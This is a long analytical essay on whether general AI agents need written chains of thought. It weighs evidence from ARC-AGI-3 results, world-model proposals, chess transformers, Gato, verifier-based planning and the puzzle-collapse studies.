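Language models have produced impressive results in mathematics. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives two more results, both about the gaps between prime numbers. For more than a decade, mathematicians knew that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered that figure to 240, and Astra helped lower it to 186. Astra also improved a bound on unusually large gaps, in which one term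 had not changed for over 80 years. OpenAI published an abridged chain of thought with each proof. But mathematics is the easiest place to argue that writing matters, because a proof is itself a series of written steps, whereas an agent in an unfamiliar environment only has to take the right actions.

ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of Yao's claim. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes the benchmark as a set of new turn-based games without instructions. At each step the agent receives a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions. The agent has to work out what the objects are, what the actions do and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games. The score compares the number of actions an agent takes on each level with a human baseline, so an agent that wins by trying everything scores badly.

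Frontier models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it came out in March 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% by July, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that, on the adapted setup at the highest reasoning effort, Astra took fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. CALM, by contrast, had needed millions of steps to get better at one game. ARC Prize's *Results*, which do not distinguish between the two setups, show GPT-6.2 at 100% in November and models from Google and Anthropic at over 97%. These scores are hard to reconcile with the view that models can only repeat patterns of reasoning from their training data.

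### What else changed

Written reasoning did not necessarily produce those scores. The models that scored under 1% in March could already reason at length, and OpenAI had released its first reasoning model 18 months earlier. Even in November, ARC Prize listed Inkling 2 Small with a score of 81.7% on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which call for reasoning, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

Some of the rise came from the software around the models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of the history once the text exceeded 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol could see recent moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old text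 instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much.

The model did much better when it could reread its thoughts, which seems to support Yao directly. OpenAI also noticed that keeping the reasoning made the model better at learning a game as it played. But the published score is for both settings combined, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from remembering earlier thoughts and how much from remembering earlier moves and their results. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize defended its standard setup as the fair way to compare models from different developers.

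Tools can matter even more. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built a harness that has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games and a combination of two Claude models scored about 99%, with no change to any model's parameters. The models still wrote a great deal, but much of it was code, and a computer did some of the working out by running it.

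The most direct evidence comes from ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra at different levels of reasoning effort, on games that it does not publish:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

On the standard setup, increasing the reasoning effort from "low" upwards helps a lot. On the adapted setup, which keeps the model's earlier work between steps, it makes almost no difference, and Astra plays nearly perfectly with reasoning effort set to none.

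This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks current agents must reason in writing before they act, but it isn't decisive, because a model with its reasoning effort set to none can still write notes. Astra's notes in these games recorded objects, rules and unfinished plans in its own shorthand, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". Notes like these are written intermediate steps, even when the reasoning effort is set to none. Heavier use of notes might also explain why Astra did better on the standard setup with no reasoning than with a little. On the adapted setup, running Astra with no reasoning cost $23,457, against $18,817 at high effort, so the model was either taking more turns or processing more text in each. ARC Prize does not report how much Astra wrote in its notes at each setting.

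Greater computing power is another explanation for the record. Pachocki himself credits most progress to it and sees new algorithms largely as discoveries made along the way. The earliest successes already combined reasoning with heavy computation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes tests in which the reasoning model o3 produced either 6 or 1,024 samples, and the larger number took 172 times as much computing. OpenAI attributes Astra to years of combined work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment.

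OpenAI also says Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps than its predecessor. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. Pachocki adds that better pre-training has made models much smarter even without verbalised reasoning. If the amount of written reasoning were what made agents capable, we would expect more capable models to write more. A few well-chosen steps could still be indispensable.

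To measure how much written reasoning contributes, a developer would have to train two copies of one pretrained model with the same reinforcement learning and the same tools, but let only one of them write thoughts. Turning off Astra's reasoning doesn't measure this, because Astra trained with reasoning on. Writing out its thoughts during training may have taught it skills that it can now use without writing.

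The argument therefore best supports the claim that the language models of 2024 and 2025 probably needed written reasoning to become general agents. It does not show that every possible system needs written reasoning, since Yao starts from a model that has learned from human text. For the models of late 2026, the claim is already doubtful on ARC-AGI-3, unless their notes substituted for the missing reasoning. Written steps may still be necessary in training, which none of these comparisons tests. Yao's argument also gives a reason to doubt that hidden computation could simply replace words. If thoughts transfer to new tasks because people have written similar ones down, a private code that nobody has written in should transfer less well.

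## The case that an agent can do without written steps

A model that thinks in human words can draw on everything people have written, but it's limited to a medium that people developed for talking to each other. Some prominent researchers expect better agents to think in another way. Even if words are a good medium for thought, an agent may not need to write out its steps. Training may be able to turn slow deliberation into a quick response, and an agent that acts over many steps may get the intermediate results it needs from its environment.

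### Words as a narrow channel

A token chosen from a vocabulary of V tokens can carry at most log₂ V bits. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes Gato, a DeepMind agent with a vocabulary of 33,024 tokens, so each token carries at most about 15 bits. Inside the network, the same token is a vector of 2,048 numbers. At 16 bits per number, the vector takes up 32,768 bits, about 2,200 times as much. A model that writes a token and reads it back seems to lose nearly all of what the vector holds.

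The comparison exaggerates the loss. No network fills its vectors with 32,768 bits of useful information. Attention also lets later passes read the vectors of earlier ones directly, though it can't move information from a higher layer to a lower one. The 15-bit limit therefore applies only to what the last layers have worked out and the first layers of a later pass need. This is enough for many purposes. For example, a price in whole dollars below $1,000 takes only 10 bits. The limit matters more for thoughts that are hard to put into words, such as the layout of a room.

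In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025), two leading reinforcement learning researchers, object to human language on broader grounds. They accept that a language model can in principle carry out any algorithm by adding tokens to its own context, but they think it "highly unlikely" that human language is the best way to do this. A system that learned how to think from experience might find a more efficient method, perhaps using continuous quantities. They also worry that an agent trained on human thoughts could inherit human mistakes. If those thoughts came from 5,000 years ago, the agent might have explained physical events by spirits, and it would have needed experiments to learn better.

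Silver and Sutton's example of a system that learned from experience is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated 100 million more. But a formal proof is a series of written steps in a stricter language than English, so AlphaProof is better evidence that an agent can do without human language than that it can do without writing. Silver and Sutton also acknowledge that earlier agents such as AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against themselves, never progressed to open-ended problems. They attribute the generality of language models to human data, which is close to Yao's view.

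LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes a design for thinking without words. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then at Meta, gives the agent a world model that predicts what its actions would lead to. An encoder turns an observation x into an abstract representation s₀, the world model predicts later states, and a cost function C rates them:

s₀ = Enc(x),  sₜ₊₁ = Pred(sₜ, aₜ),  F = Σₜ C(sₜ)

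The agent searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost F, carries out the first action or two, observes the result and plans again. For the traveller stranded in Denver, it might simulate booking the flight through Chicago with two paid bags, predict that she would go over her $150 limit, and assign that outcome a high F. It would then simulate the Atlanta booking, get a lower F and choose that flight. LeCun calls this process reasoning, although the agent compares the same two options as the one that wrote out its sums without producing any text.

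Research on the brain shows that humans can think without language. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews studies of people with severe aphasia, a loss of language usually caused by brain damage. Some of these people can barely produce or understand a sentence but can still do mathematics, make plans and solve logic problems. Brain scans of healthy people also show little activity in the areas that process language during mathematical reasoning, formal logic and the reading of computer code.

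The evidence that people can reason without language is strongest for adults. Deaf children who grow up for years with little or no language can still learn mathematics and reason about causes, but some kinds of reasoning develop late. The evidence also doesn't show that people think without symbols, a question Fedorenko and colleagues leave open. The digit "9", for example, is a symbol but doesn't engage the brain's language areas. Watumull replies in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool* that language creates thoughts and is mainly for communicating with oneself, but this is hard to reconcile with the patients who reason well without language.

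Transformers might need language to think even if people don't. A brain can work on a problem for several seconds and feed activity back through the same circuits, so an aphasic patient who can't write still has somewhere to keep an intermediate result. A standard transformer can return a result from its last layers to its first only by writing it out. The research may even support written reasoning. Fedorenko and colleagues argue that the need to communicate has made language learnable, easy to produce and understand, and robust to noise, all of which are also useful in messages from one forward pass to the next.

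The main difficulty with a wider channel is training a model to use it. With a written trace, training can correct the model at every token, and it can work on the whole trace at once because all the earlier steps are given. But nobody knows which 2,048 numbers should stand for "Chicago costs $160", so a model trained only on the right booking would have to learn a useful code on its own. Each hidden step would also depend on the one before, so the correction would have to be passed back through the whole sequence.

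LeCun recognises related problems. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says prediction is easy for text because the number of possible words is finite, whereas nobody knows how to assign probabilities to all possible video frames. Predicting abstract representations avoids this problem but risks collapse, in which the encoder ignores its input and always produces the same output, making the prediction perfect but useless. In the 2022 paper, he also warns that finding the best actions may be very difficult, and he leaves open how an agent would learn to split a complex task into subgoals.

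LeCun has also underestimated language models. LeCun (2024) listed reasoning, planning, mathematics and tool use among the things they were not good at. They have since produced new results about prime numbers and mastered the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. In lecture slides from April, LeCun (2026) still proposes searching over actions with a world model. The capacity of a vector is not evidence that this is a better way to build agents, though it may prove to be.

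### Turning deliberation into a quick response

People who have practised a skill often no longer need to think it through, and the agent in LeCun's design learns in a similar way. It first finds good actions ǎₜ by planning slowly. Training then adjusts a fast policy A, which maps each state directly to an action, to reduce the difference D(ǎₜ, A(sₜ)) between the planned actions and its own. LeCun describes the new skill as "compiled" into the policy.

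In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried this on chess. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a very strong chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position. Stockfish searches through possible continuations to make its estimates. Computing all 15.3 billion estimates one at a time would take about 24 years.

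The researchers then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the estimates without searching. In position s it plays

a*(s) = the legal move a with the highest Q(s, a)

where Q is the predicted chance of winning. The model runs once for each legal move, of which there are typically about 30. No run uses the result of another, so this is a comparison of 30 separate judgements and not a chain of reasoning.

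The model reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It can't have done this by memorising positions, because nearly every game soon reaches one that was not in the training data. It also fully solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles, and only 1.33% of their starting positions had appeared in training. Its rating against other programs was much lower, at 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that programs may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and that the two groups of opponents may not be comparable.

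They also held a tournament that included two other chess programs, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, with and without search:

| Player | Searches during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained on Stockfish's estimates | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, value network only | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network only | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
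| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, with the time limit used for training | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

Adding search improved Leela's rating by 440 points. By the standard rating formula, the version with search should score about 93% against the version without. The transformer is also rated more than 400 points below the engine used to train it. Training has replaced much of the search, but searching during the game still improves play.

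A better network could close some of the gap. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, describes transformers designed for chess. Ruoss and colleagues report that these outperform their own models at a similar size while using less computation. Extra layers alone may not be enough. In tests on small models with the same number of parameters, puzzle accuracy rose from 79.5% with 8 layers to 81.3% with 16, but fell back to 79.5% with 32.

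Chess is unusually suited to this method because Stockfish can label any number of positions. A developer could write a similar program for rebooking flights, but not for every task that a general agent might meet. A language model that reasons in writing could do the labelling instead. Training would then still depend on written reasoning, even if the finished agent produced none.

Gato was an early attempt to cover many tasks with one quick policy. It had 1.2 billion parameters and learned to chat, caption images, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm. Reed and colleagues turned everything, including camera images and the positions of the arm's joints, into one long sequence of tokens s₁, s₂ and so on. They trained Gato to minimise

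L(θ) = −Σₗ mₗ log p_θ(sₗ | s₁…sₗ₋₁)

where mₗ is 1 for text and actions and 0 for observations. This is ordinary imitation, and most of the data came from specialist agents, each trained on a single task. A typical sequence went from observation to action to the next observation, with no reasoning between them.

Gato scored above 50 on more than 450 of 604 control tasks, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the specialist for each task scores 100. It matched or beat the average human score on 23 Atari games. One network can therefore act in hundreds of settings without written reasoning, but Gato had trained on all of these tasks.

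Gato had more difficulty with new tasks. Reed and colleagues left four tasks out of the training data and fine-tuned a smaller version of Gato on demonstrations of each. Its earlier training helped with three of them but not with the Atari game Boxing, where a network trained from scratch seemed to do best. In another test, the full-size Gato had to stack blue blocks on green ones after learning only to stack red on blue. After 500 demonstrations, which took people nearly three hours to record, it succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a model trained only on the new task. *RoboCat* (2023), which largely follows Gato's training method, also describes fine-tuning on 100 to 1,000 demonstrations for each new task on a real robot.

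Gato therefore falls short of a general agent in the sense used here, because it couldn't enter an unfamiliar setting and work out what to do. It is unclear whether written reasoning would have helped, because Gato, like CALM, had other handicaps. Reed and colleagues kept the model small so that it could control a robot in real time, and its context of 1,024 tokens was too short for it to learn much from demonstrations in the prompt.

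### The world as a record of earlier steps

Gato had its recent observations and actions in its input. The chess transformer received only the current position, with almost no information about earlier moves, and it sometimes failed to finish games it was winning. In one game it could have forced checkmate in three moves but chose a line that needed five. Both looked like certain wins, and it could have switched plans again on the next move. Ruoss and colleagues worked around this by letting Stockfish choose among the top moves whenever all of them looked almost certain to win, so Stockfish's help contributes slightly to the model's rating. They say the real solution requires access to the game's history. A record of the game's moves might help the model stick to a plan, even if it never wrote the plan down.

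An agent in a loop gets such a record automatically. When the agent in the Denver example makes its booking, its history holds the fares and ticket types but not the totals, because none of its tools returns a price that includes bags. The passes that produce the booking still have to add the bag fees and compare the totals.

If the airline added a tool that quotes full prices, the agent could request quotes for Chicago with two paid bags and Atlanta with one. Both totals would appear in its history, and the agent would only have to compare them. The airline's computer would have done the addition, so the agent would have intermediate results in writing without writing any reasoning itself. With suitable tools, an agent could do a lot of its thinking this way.

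However, this only works for results that the world can supply. The agent's own actions can record very little of what it has worked out. When it makes the booking, it can choose among three flights and zero, one or two paid bags. That makes nine possibilities, or just over 3 bits, and the format of the call fixes nearly everything else. Fifty tokens of reasoning could carry up to 750 bits. An agent that has partly worked out a problem therefore can't store its partial results in its actions. It could save them with a note-taking tool, but that would also be writing down its steps.

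Finding things out by acting can also be risky. An agent can get a price quote for free, but it shouldn't buy the Chicago ticket just to see the total. LeCun gives this as a reason for agents to have world models, which let them imagine mistakes that could be costly or dangerous in the real world before making them.

### What a general agent must have learned

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an intelligent agent can observe and react without representing its surroundings internally. A theorem by Richens and colleagues contradicts part of this. It shows that an agent that is general in their sense must have learned a world model, even if nobody trained it to make predictions.

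The proof extracts the model from the agent's choices. In simplified form, suppose an attempt to make a connection in Chicago succeeds 80% of the time. To find out whether an agent has learned this, we offer it a choice between two goals for 100 attempts: making the connection at most 50 times, or more than 50 times. An agent that is good at reaching its goals will choose "more than 50". As we raise the number, "at most" becomes the better choice at around 80, and we can infer the probability from where the agent switches. Repeating this for every situation and action gives a complete model of the environment.

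If P is the true probability that an action leads to a particular state, and P̂ is the estimate recovered from the agent, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here n is the number of sub-goals the agent can handle, and δ is its failure rate relative to the best possible agent. With P = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.19 for n = 11 and 0.06 for n = 101. An agent that can manage longer goals must therefore have a more accurate model. The theorem doesn't apply to agents that only pursue immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can act perfectly even though its choices carry no information about these probabilities.

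The proof assumes a finite, fully observable environment with fixed rules, which is far from an agent's situation on the internet. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that the agent can only partly observe. It also shows that a model can be recovered even from less general agents, tested only on goals built from two different sub-goals. Richens and colleagues tried the method in a small random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered model still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

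Richens and colleagues prove that a general agent's behaviour contains the information in a world model, but they say explicitly that the theorem doesn't show what the agent uses that information for. So the theorem doesn't imply that a general agent must reason, even though a world model is what one would use for planning. A table listing the right action for every possible history and goal would be impossibly large, but it would count as a general agent. The same questions would extract an accurate world model from it, although it never predicts or plans anything. Real agents have to be far more compact, and the theorem doesn't establish how much computation they need to choose well, because it assumes an agent that already does.

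## The case that traces are not reasoning and planning needs outside checks

In the view of Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University with a background in planning algorithms, a language model can suggest plausible plans, but a separate program should check any plan that must be dependable. He thinks the model's written steps imitate the look of reasoning. If he is right, a general agent needs a good checker more than it needs a chain of thought. This puts him at odds with both people who want agents to think in words and people who want them to think in hidden activations, since both groups want the model itself to do the planning.

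### Plausible plans and correct plans

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, say that planning requires both knowing which actions are available and what they do, and combining those actions so that no step interferes with another. Language models are good at the first because they are trained on so much text. A model can write a wedding plan that looks sensible, and nobody notices whether the steps fit together because nobody follows the text exactly.

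The researchers tested the second part on Blocks World, a planning problem about rearranging stacks of blocks one block at a time. GPT-4 solved 35% of 600 problems and Claude 3 Opus solved 59%. When the researchers gave the actions and objects misleading names but kept the rules the same, GPT-4 solved one problem out of 600 and Claude 3 Opus solved none. The names would not affect an ordinary planning program. The researchers concluded that the models were mostly recalling plans similar to plans in their training data, which the researchers call approximate retrieval.

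In graph colouring, where connected points must get different colours, GPT-4 did worse when it criticised its own attempts than when it gave its first answer, because it rejected some correct colourings. It was no better at judging solutions than at finding them.

Kambhampati and colleagues also argue that a system that spends the same time on every token, however hard the question, can't be doing principled reasoning. This is a fair point about a single forward pass, but a model that writes out steps can use more passes on harder questions. They reply that a chain of thought changes the original prompt. That is true, but the model still does the extra computation.

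### Proposing and checking

Their alternative is LLM-Modulo, a loop in which the model proposes a plan and a set of critics test it. A controller turns the critics' feedback into a new prompt, and the model generates another plan. Hard critics test correctness and can include VAL, a program that checks a plan against a formal description of the actions and their effects. Soft critics assess qualities such as style and may themselves be language models. The loop ends when every hard critic accepts the plan.

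Suppose block C sits on block A, with block B beside them on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The loop might go like this:

| Round | Model's plan | Checker's reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Put A on B, then B on C | Step 1 fails: C is on top of A |
| 2 | Put C on the table, A on B, then B on C | Step 3 fails: A is on top of B |
| 3 | Put C on the table, B on C, then A on B | Valid, and reaches the goal |

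The second plan fixes the reported error but achieves half of the goal in a way that blocks the other half. The checker only has to determine whether each move is legal and where the blocks end up, not how to build a tower. Critics can also give less information, by reporting only that the plan failed, or more, by suggesting a repair.

With VAL checking the model's plans, success in Blocks World rose to 82% within 15 rounds. It reached 70% in Logistics, another standard planning problem, but only about 10% in the version of Blocks World with misleading names. If the model's plans were independent guesses, each with a 35% chance of being right, 15 rounds would solve 1 − 0.65¹⁵, or 99.8%, of the Blocks World problems. The actual figure of 82% suggests that on some problems the model kept proposing bad plans despite the checker's feedback. Any plan the checker accepts is correct if the description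 of the world is correct, but the model may never produce such a plan.

A general agent would also need a checker for each new kind of task. For the traveller stranded in Denver, a short program could confirm that a booking arrives by six and costs no more than $150 extra, including bags. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that language models help write such checkers and that people review them once for each domain. They tried this on a travel-planning test where the best prompting methods succeeded only 0.7% of the time with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Adding checkers raised the success rate about sixfold, and the model could write many of them itself.

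Later systems divide the work differently. In *SokoBench* (2026), reasoning models translate box-pushing puzzles into a formal planning language and a conventional planner solves them, which takes considerably longer than letting the model reason alone. In *LeanPlan* (2026), a language model writes heuristics that estimate the distance to the goal. Proofs show that these estimates are never too high, so a standard search method can guarantee an optimal plan. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) keeps the model's reasoning but puts it in a structured format, so that a program can find and correct the faulty step.

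### What a trace might be for

Reasoning models appeared later in 2024 and were much better at planning puzzles. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, explain the improvement as a version of LLM-Modulo moved into training. They describe training with outcome reward, which doesn't require the intermediate steps to be valid, as "compiling the signal from the verifier" into the model's parameters.

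They suggest that the written steps work as an addition to the prompt. For a task T, an addition PA is useful if

P(the model solves T, given T + PA) > P(the model solves T, given T alone)

and it can satisfy this without making sense to a person. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, published in July 2026, Kambhampati compares the process to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory.

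His group tested this with transformers trained on mazes. Each training example contained the maze, a record of how the A* search algorithm explored it, and the resulting path. The researchers could therefore check a new trace as strictly as a new path. Whether a trace was valid was only loosely related to whether the path was correct, especially on mazes unlike those in training. Trace length was also a poor guide to difficulty. Given a space with no walls, a model often wrote an extremely long trace, sometimes until it reached its length limit. The group reports that even training on deliberately wrong traces can improve accuracy.

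Readable traces can also mislead people. In another of the group's studies, people who could not check an answer themselves were more likely to accept a wrong one when they saw the trace or a summary of it.

These results make it unsafe to treat a trace as a proof, as does the chess model that often chose a move other than the one it had just rated highest. But a trace with errors can still hold intermediate results that the model uses. Kambhampati and colleagues dismiss the "aha" that DeepSeek-R1 sometimes writes, on the grounds that the next forward pass differs only by that one token. The same argument would imply that a written "carry 1" matters little, yet the right answer to 29 + 57 depends on it.

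They also exclude tool calls from their criticism because these have effects outside the model. They accept that intermediate tokens improve accuracy, though they would not object if those tokens were no longer words. So an agent might still have to write something before it acts, even if no one could follow it as an argument.

### The puzzle experiments

The best-known evidence against reasoning models is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on four puzzles whose size could be increased step by step. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of N disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves. The paper mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, V3. Each model made 25 attempts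 at each size and could write up to 64,000 tokens.

On small puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and wrote less. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, every model's accuracy fell to about zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. Near that point they also started to write less reasoning, although most were far below their length limit. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt, so that a model only had to follow it, didn't improve performance.

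*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) identified a serious mistake in Apple's River Crossing test, which counted models as failing on puzzles that have no solution. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is present. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat for three. Lawsen also pointed out that some models stopped partway through a Tower of Hanoi solution and explained that the list of moves would be too long. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models succeeded nearly every time in under 5,000 tokens.

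This reply has weaknesses too. Lawsen ran few trials and acknowledges that the collapse came well before the models reached their output limits. The program for the Tower of Hanoi is a textbook exercise, so a model could have reproduced it from its training data.

Shojaee and colleagues then removed the impossible crossings and the largest towers, and kept their conclusion. Models still failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Claude made about 100 correct moves in the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi but went wrong after about four in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few large River Crossing puzzles because these are rare on the web. This fits Kambhampati's idea of approximate retrieval better than a general inability to follow steps.

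Compounding errors may explain part of the collapse. A model that makes each move correctly 99% of the time will solve Tower of Hanoi with five disks (31 moves) in 73% of attempts, with eight disks (255 moves) in 8%, and with ten disks (1,023 moves) in 0.003%. Accuracy on whole puzzles can therefore fall almost to zero while accuracy per move stays the same. But a 1% error rate would have little effect over the 11 moves of River Crossing, and it doesn't explain why models wrote less as the puzzles got harder.

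Losing track of the disks does not seem to explain why models fail at the Tower of Hanoi. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (October 2025), Su, Marques and colleagues let models play the game through tool calls, using software that returned the current position after every move and blocked illegal moves. Performance collapsed at fewer disks than when the models wrote out the whole solution at once. The agents went round in loops, and with eight disks they repeated an earlier sequence of moves about 40% of the time when they returned to a position they had already reached.

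This counts against the hope that an agent can use its environment in place of memory. But each agent played only one puzzle, once at each size. The agents were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 without their reasoning modes, so the experiment doesn't show whether reasoning before each move would have broken the loops.

### Long exact computation

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) measures how long models can keep an exact record in writing. In its main test, the model rearranges a row of 8 to 16 items into a target order by swapping neighbours. For example, going from 1 2 3 to 3 1 2 takes two swaps. The model writes each swap and the resulting row. The table covers puzzles that need more than 20 swaps.

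| Condition | Accuracy, or gain over written reasoning alone |
|---|---|
| Written reasoning alone, twelve models | 17–42% |
| Encouraged to reason for longer | 0.6 to 1.2 points higher |
| Told the exact number of swaps needed | 3.6 to 6.9 points higher |
| Fine-tuned on 5,000 traces of the shortest possible length, one model | 0.9 points higher |
| Given a program that solves the puzzle | 76–94% |

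Guo and colleagues explain the decline with an error rate that grows along the chain. If the chance of a mistake at step i is ε₀ + ci, then the chance of completing m steps without a mistake is at most

exp(−mε₀ − cm(m + 1)/2)

For GPT-4o, they estimate ε₀ = 0.02 and c = 0.001. With these values, the formula gives an accuracy of about 50% at 22 steps and 35% at 30 steps, where the measured accuracy was 34%. They fitted the values to the same results, so this isn't an independent prediction. They call the length at which accuracy falls to 50% the deterministic horizon. It was between 19 and 31 steps for the models they tested.

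The large gain from the tool is less impressive than it looks, because the program solved the entire puzzle and the model only passed it the starting row and the target. The comparison is therefore between a language model and a search algorithm. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this gives an upper limit on the benefit of tools. The fine-tuning result is a weak basis for their claim that the limit lies in the transformer's design, because it comes from a single model with 8 billion parameters. They also capped visible output at 8,192 tokens, which may have cut off some of the longest attempts.

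The puzzle hardly requires planning either. Swapping any two neighbours that are in the wrong order relative to the target always brings the row one step closer to it, so a model can succeed without looking ahead. Its failures are in bookkeeping, so they are evidence against doing long exact computations by hand, not against reasoning in general. Guo and colleagues agree that chains of thought help on shorter problems, and they don't predict the same failures for tasks that tolerate approximate answers.

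Some agent tasks do require exact tracking. On software, web and database tasks chosen for this requirement, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 21–36% alone and 84–93% with tools. Guo and colleagues recommend that an agent use its own reasoning to choose a tool and interpret the result, and leave the exact steps to the tool. Shojaee and colleagues had not allowed tools because they wanted to test understanding. They doubted that a model unable to carry out the steps itself could write complex code or coordinate tools. That doubt now looks mistaken, since models have since written working programs that encode the rules of unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games and used them to plan.

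### What the newer results settle

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that Apple's findings came from a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. He gave no new scores on Apple's puzzles, but GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 support him. It finished nearly every game in fewer moves than most people, which an agent stuck in loops could not do.

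In May 2026, an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, a famous question about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Bubeck says the model reasoned as a person would and rejects the idea that it needed Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus does rely on Lean. So outside checkers are useful in mathematics, but the model behind at least one major result didn't need one while it worked.

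This is very hard to reconcile with the 2024 claim that language models cannot plan or reason by themselves. Kambhampati can answer that verifiers were used during training. That may well be true, but he would then be conceding that an agent can do without a checker once it has learned from one. His position also becomes harder to test, because he can count success with a checker as direct support and attribute any other success to verification compiled into the model during training. A clearer test would use a kind of problem for which no verifier was involved in training.

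He could also say that the model retrieved familiar pieces of argument and combined them. But if that produces a correct proof nobody had found before, it's unclear what "reasoning" would add. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that simulated reasoning counts as reasoning, while granting that the models don't understand in the demanding sense of having mental states.

The call for verifiers is much stronger as advice about trust. A mathematician who receives a proof from a model still has to check it, however the model found it, and a traveller would want a program to add up the bag fees before an agent spends her money. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes, but those mistakes may be harder for a person to spot. However, no program can check many of the things people want from a general agent, such as a tactful email or a sensible research plan.

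None of these successes refutes the claim that traces are not reasoning. A correct proof shows that the model as a whole works, but the proof would look the same whether the written steps produced it or merely accompanied it. OpenAI released only a rewritten summary of the chain of thought behind the unit distance proof, so outsiders can't examine the original steps. To find out what the steps contribute, researchers have to remove or change them and see whether the answer changes.

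## What a model can work out without writing anything down

A model that writes no steps can compute only in its forward passes. Theorists have proved which problems a fixed stack of layers can solve as the input grows. Experimenters make models answer immediately and measure how hard a question they can solve. The theory sets a limit on a single forward pass, but a large model can solve hard problems before it reaches that limit, and the newest models can solve much harder ones than researchers predicted in June 2026.

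### The longest chain in a forward pass

A forward pass does an enormous amount of arithmetic, mostly in parallel, but it can do only a limited number of operations in sequence, where each needs the result of the one before. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the length of this sequence by breaking a network into gates that each take at most two numbers and counting the gates on the longest path from input to output. Multiplying four inputs by their weights counts as one step, because the multiplications can happen at once. Adding the four products takes two steps, one to add them in pairs and one to add the two sums. In general, adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up.

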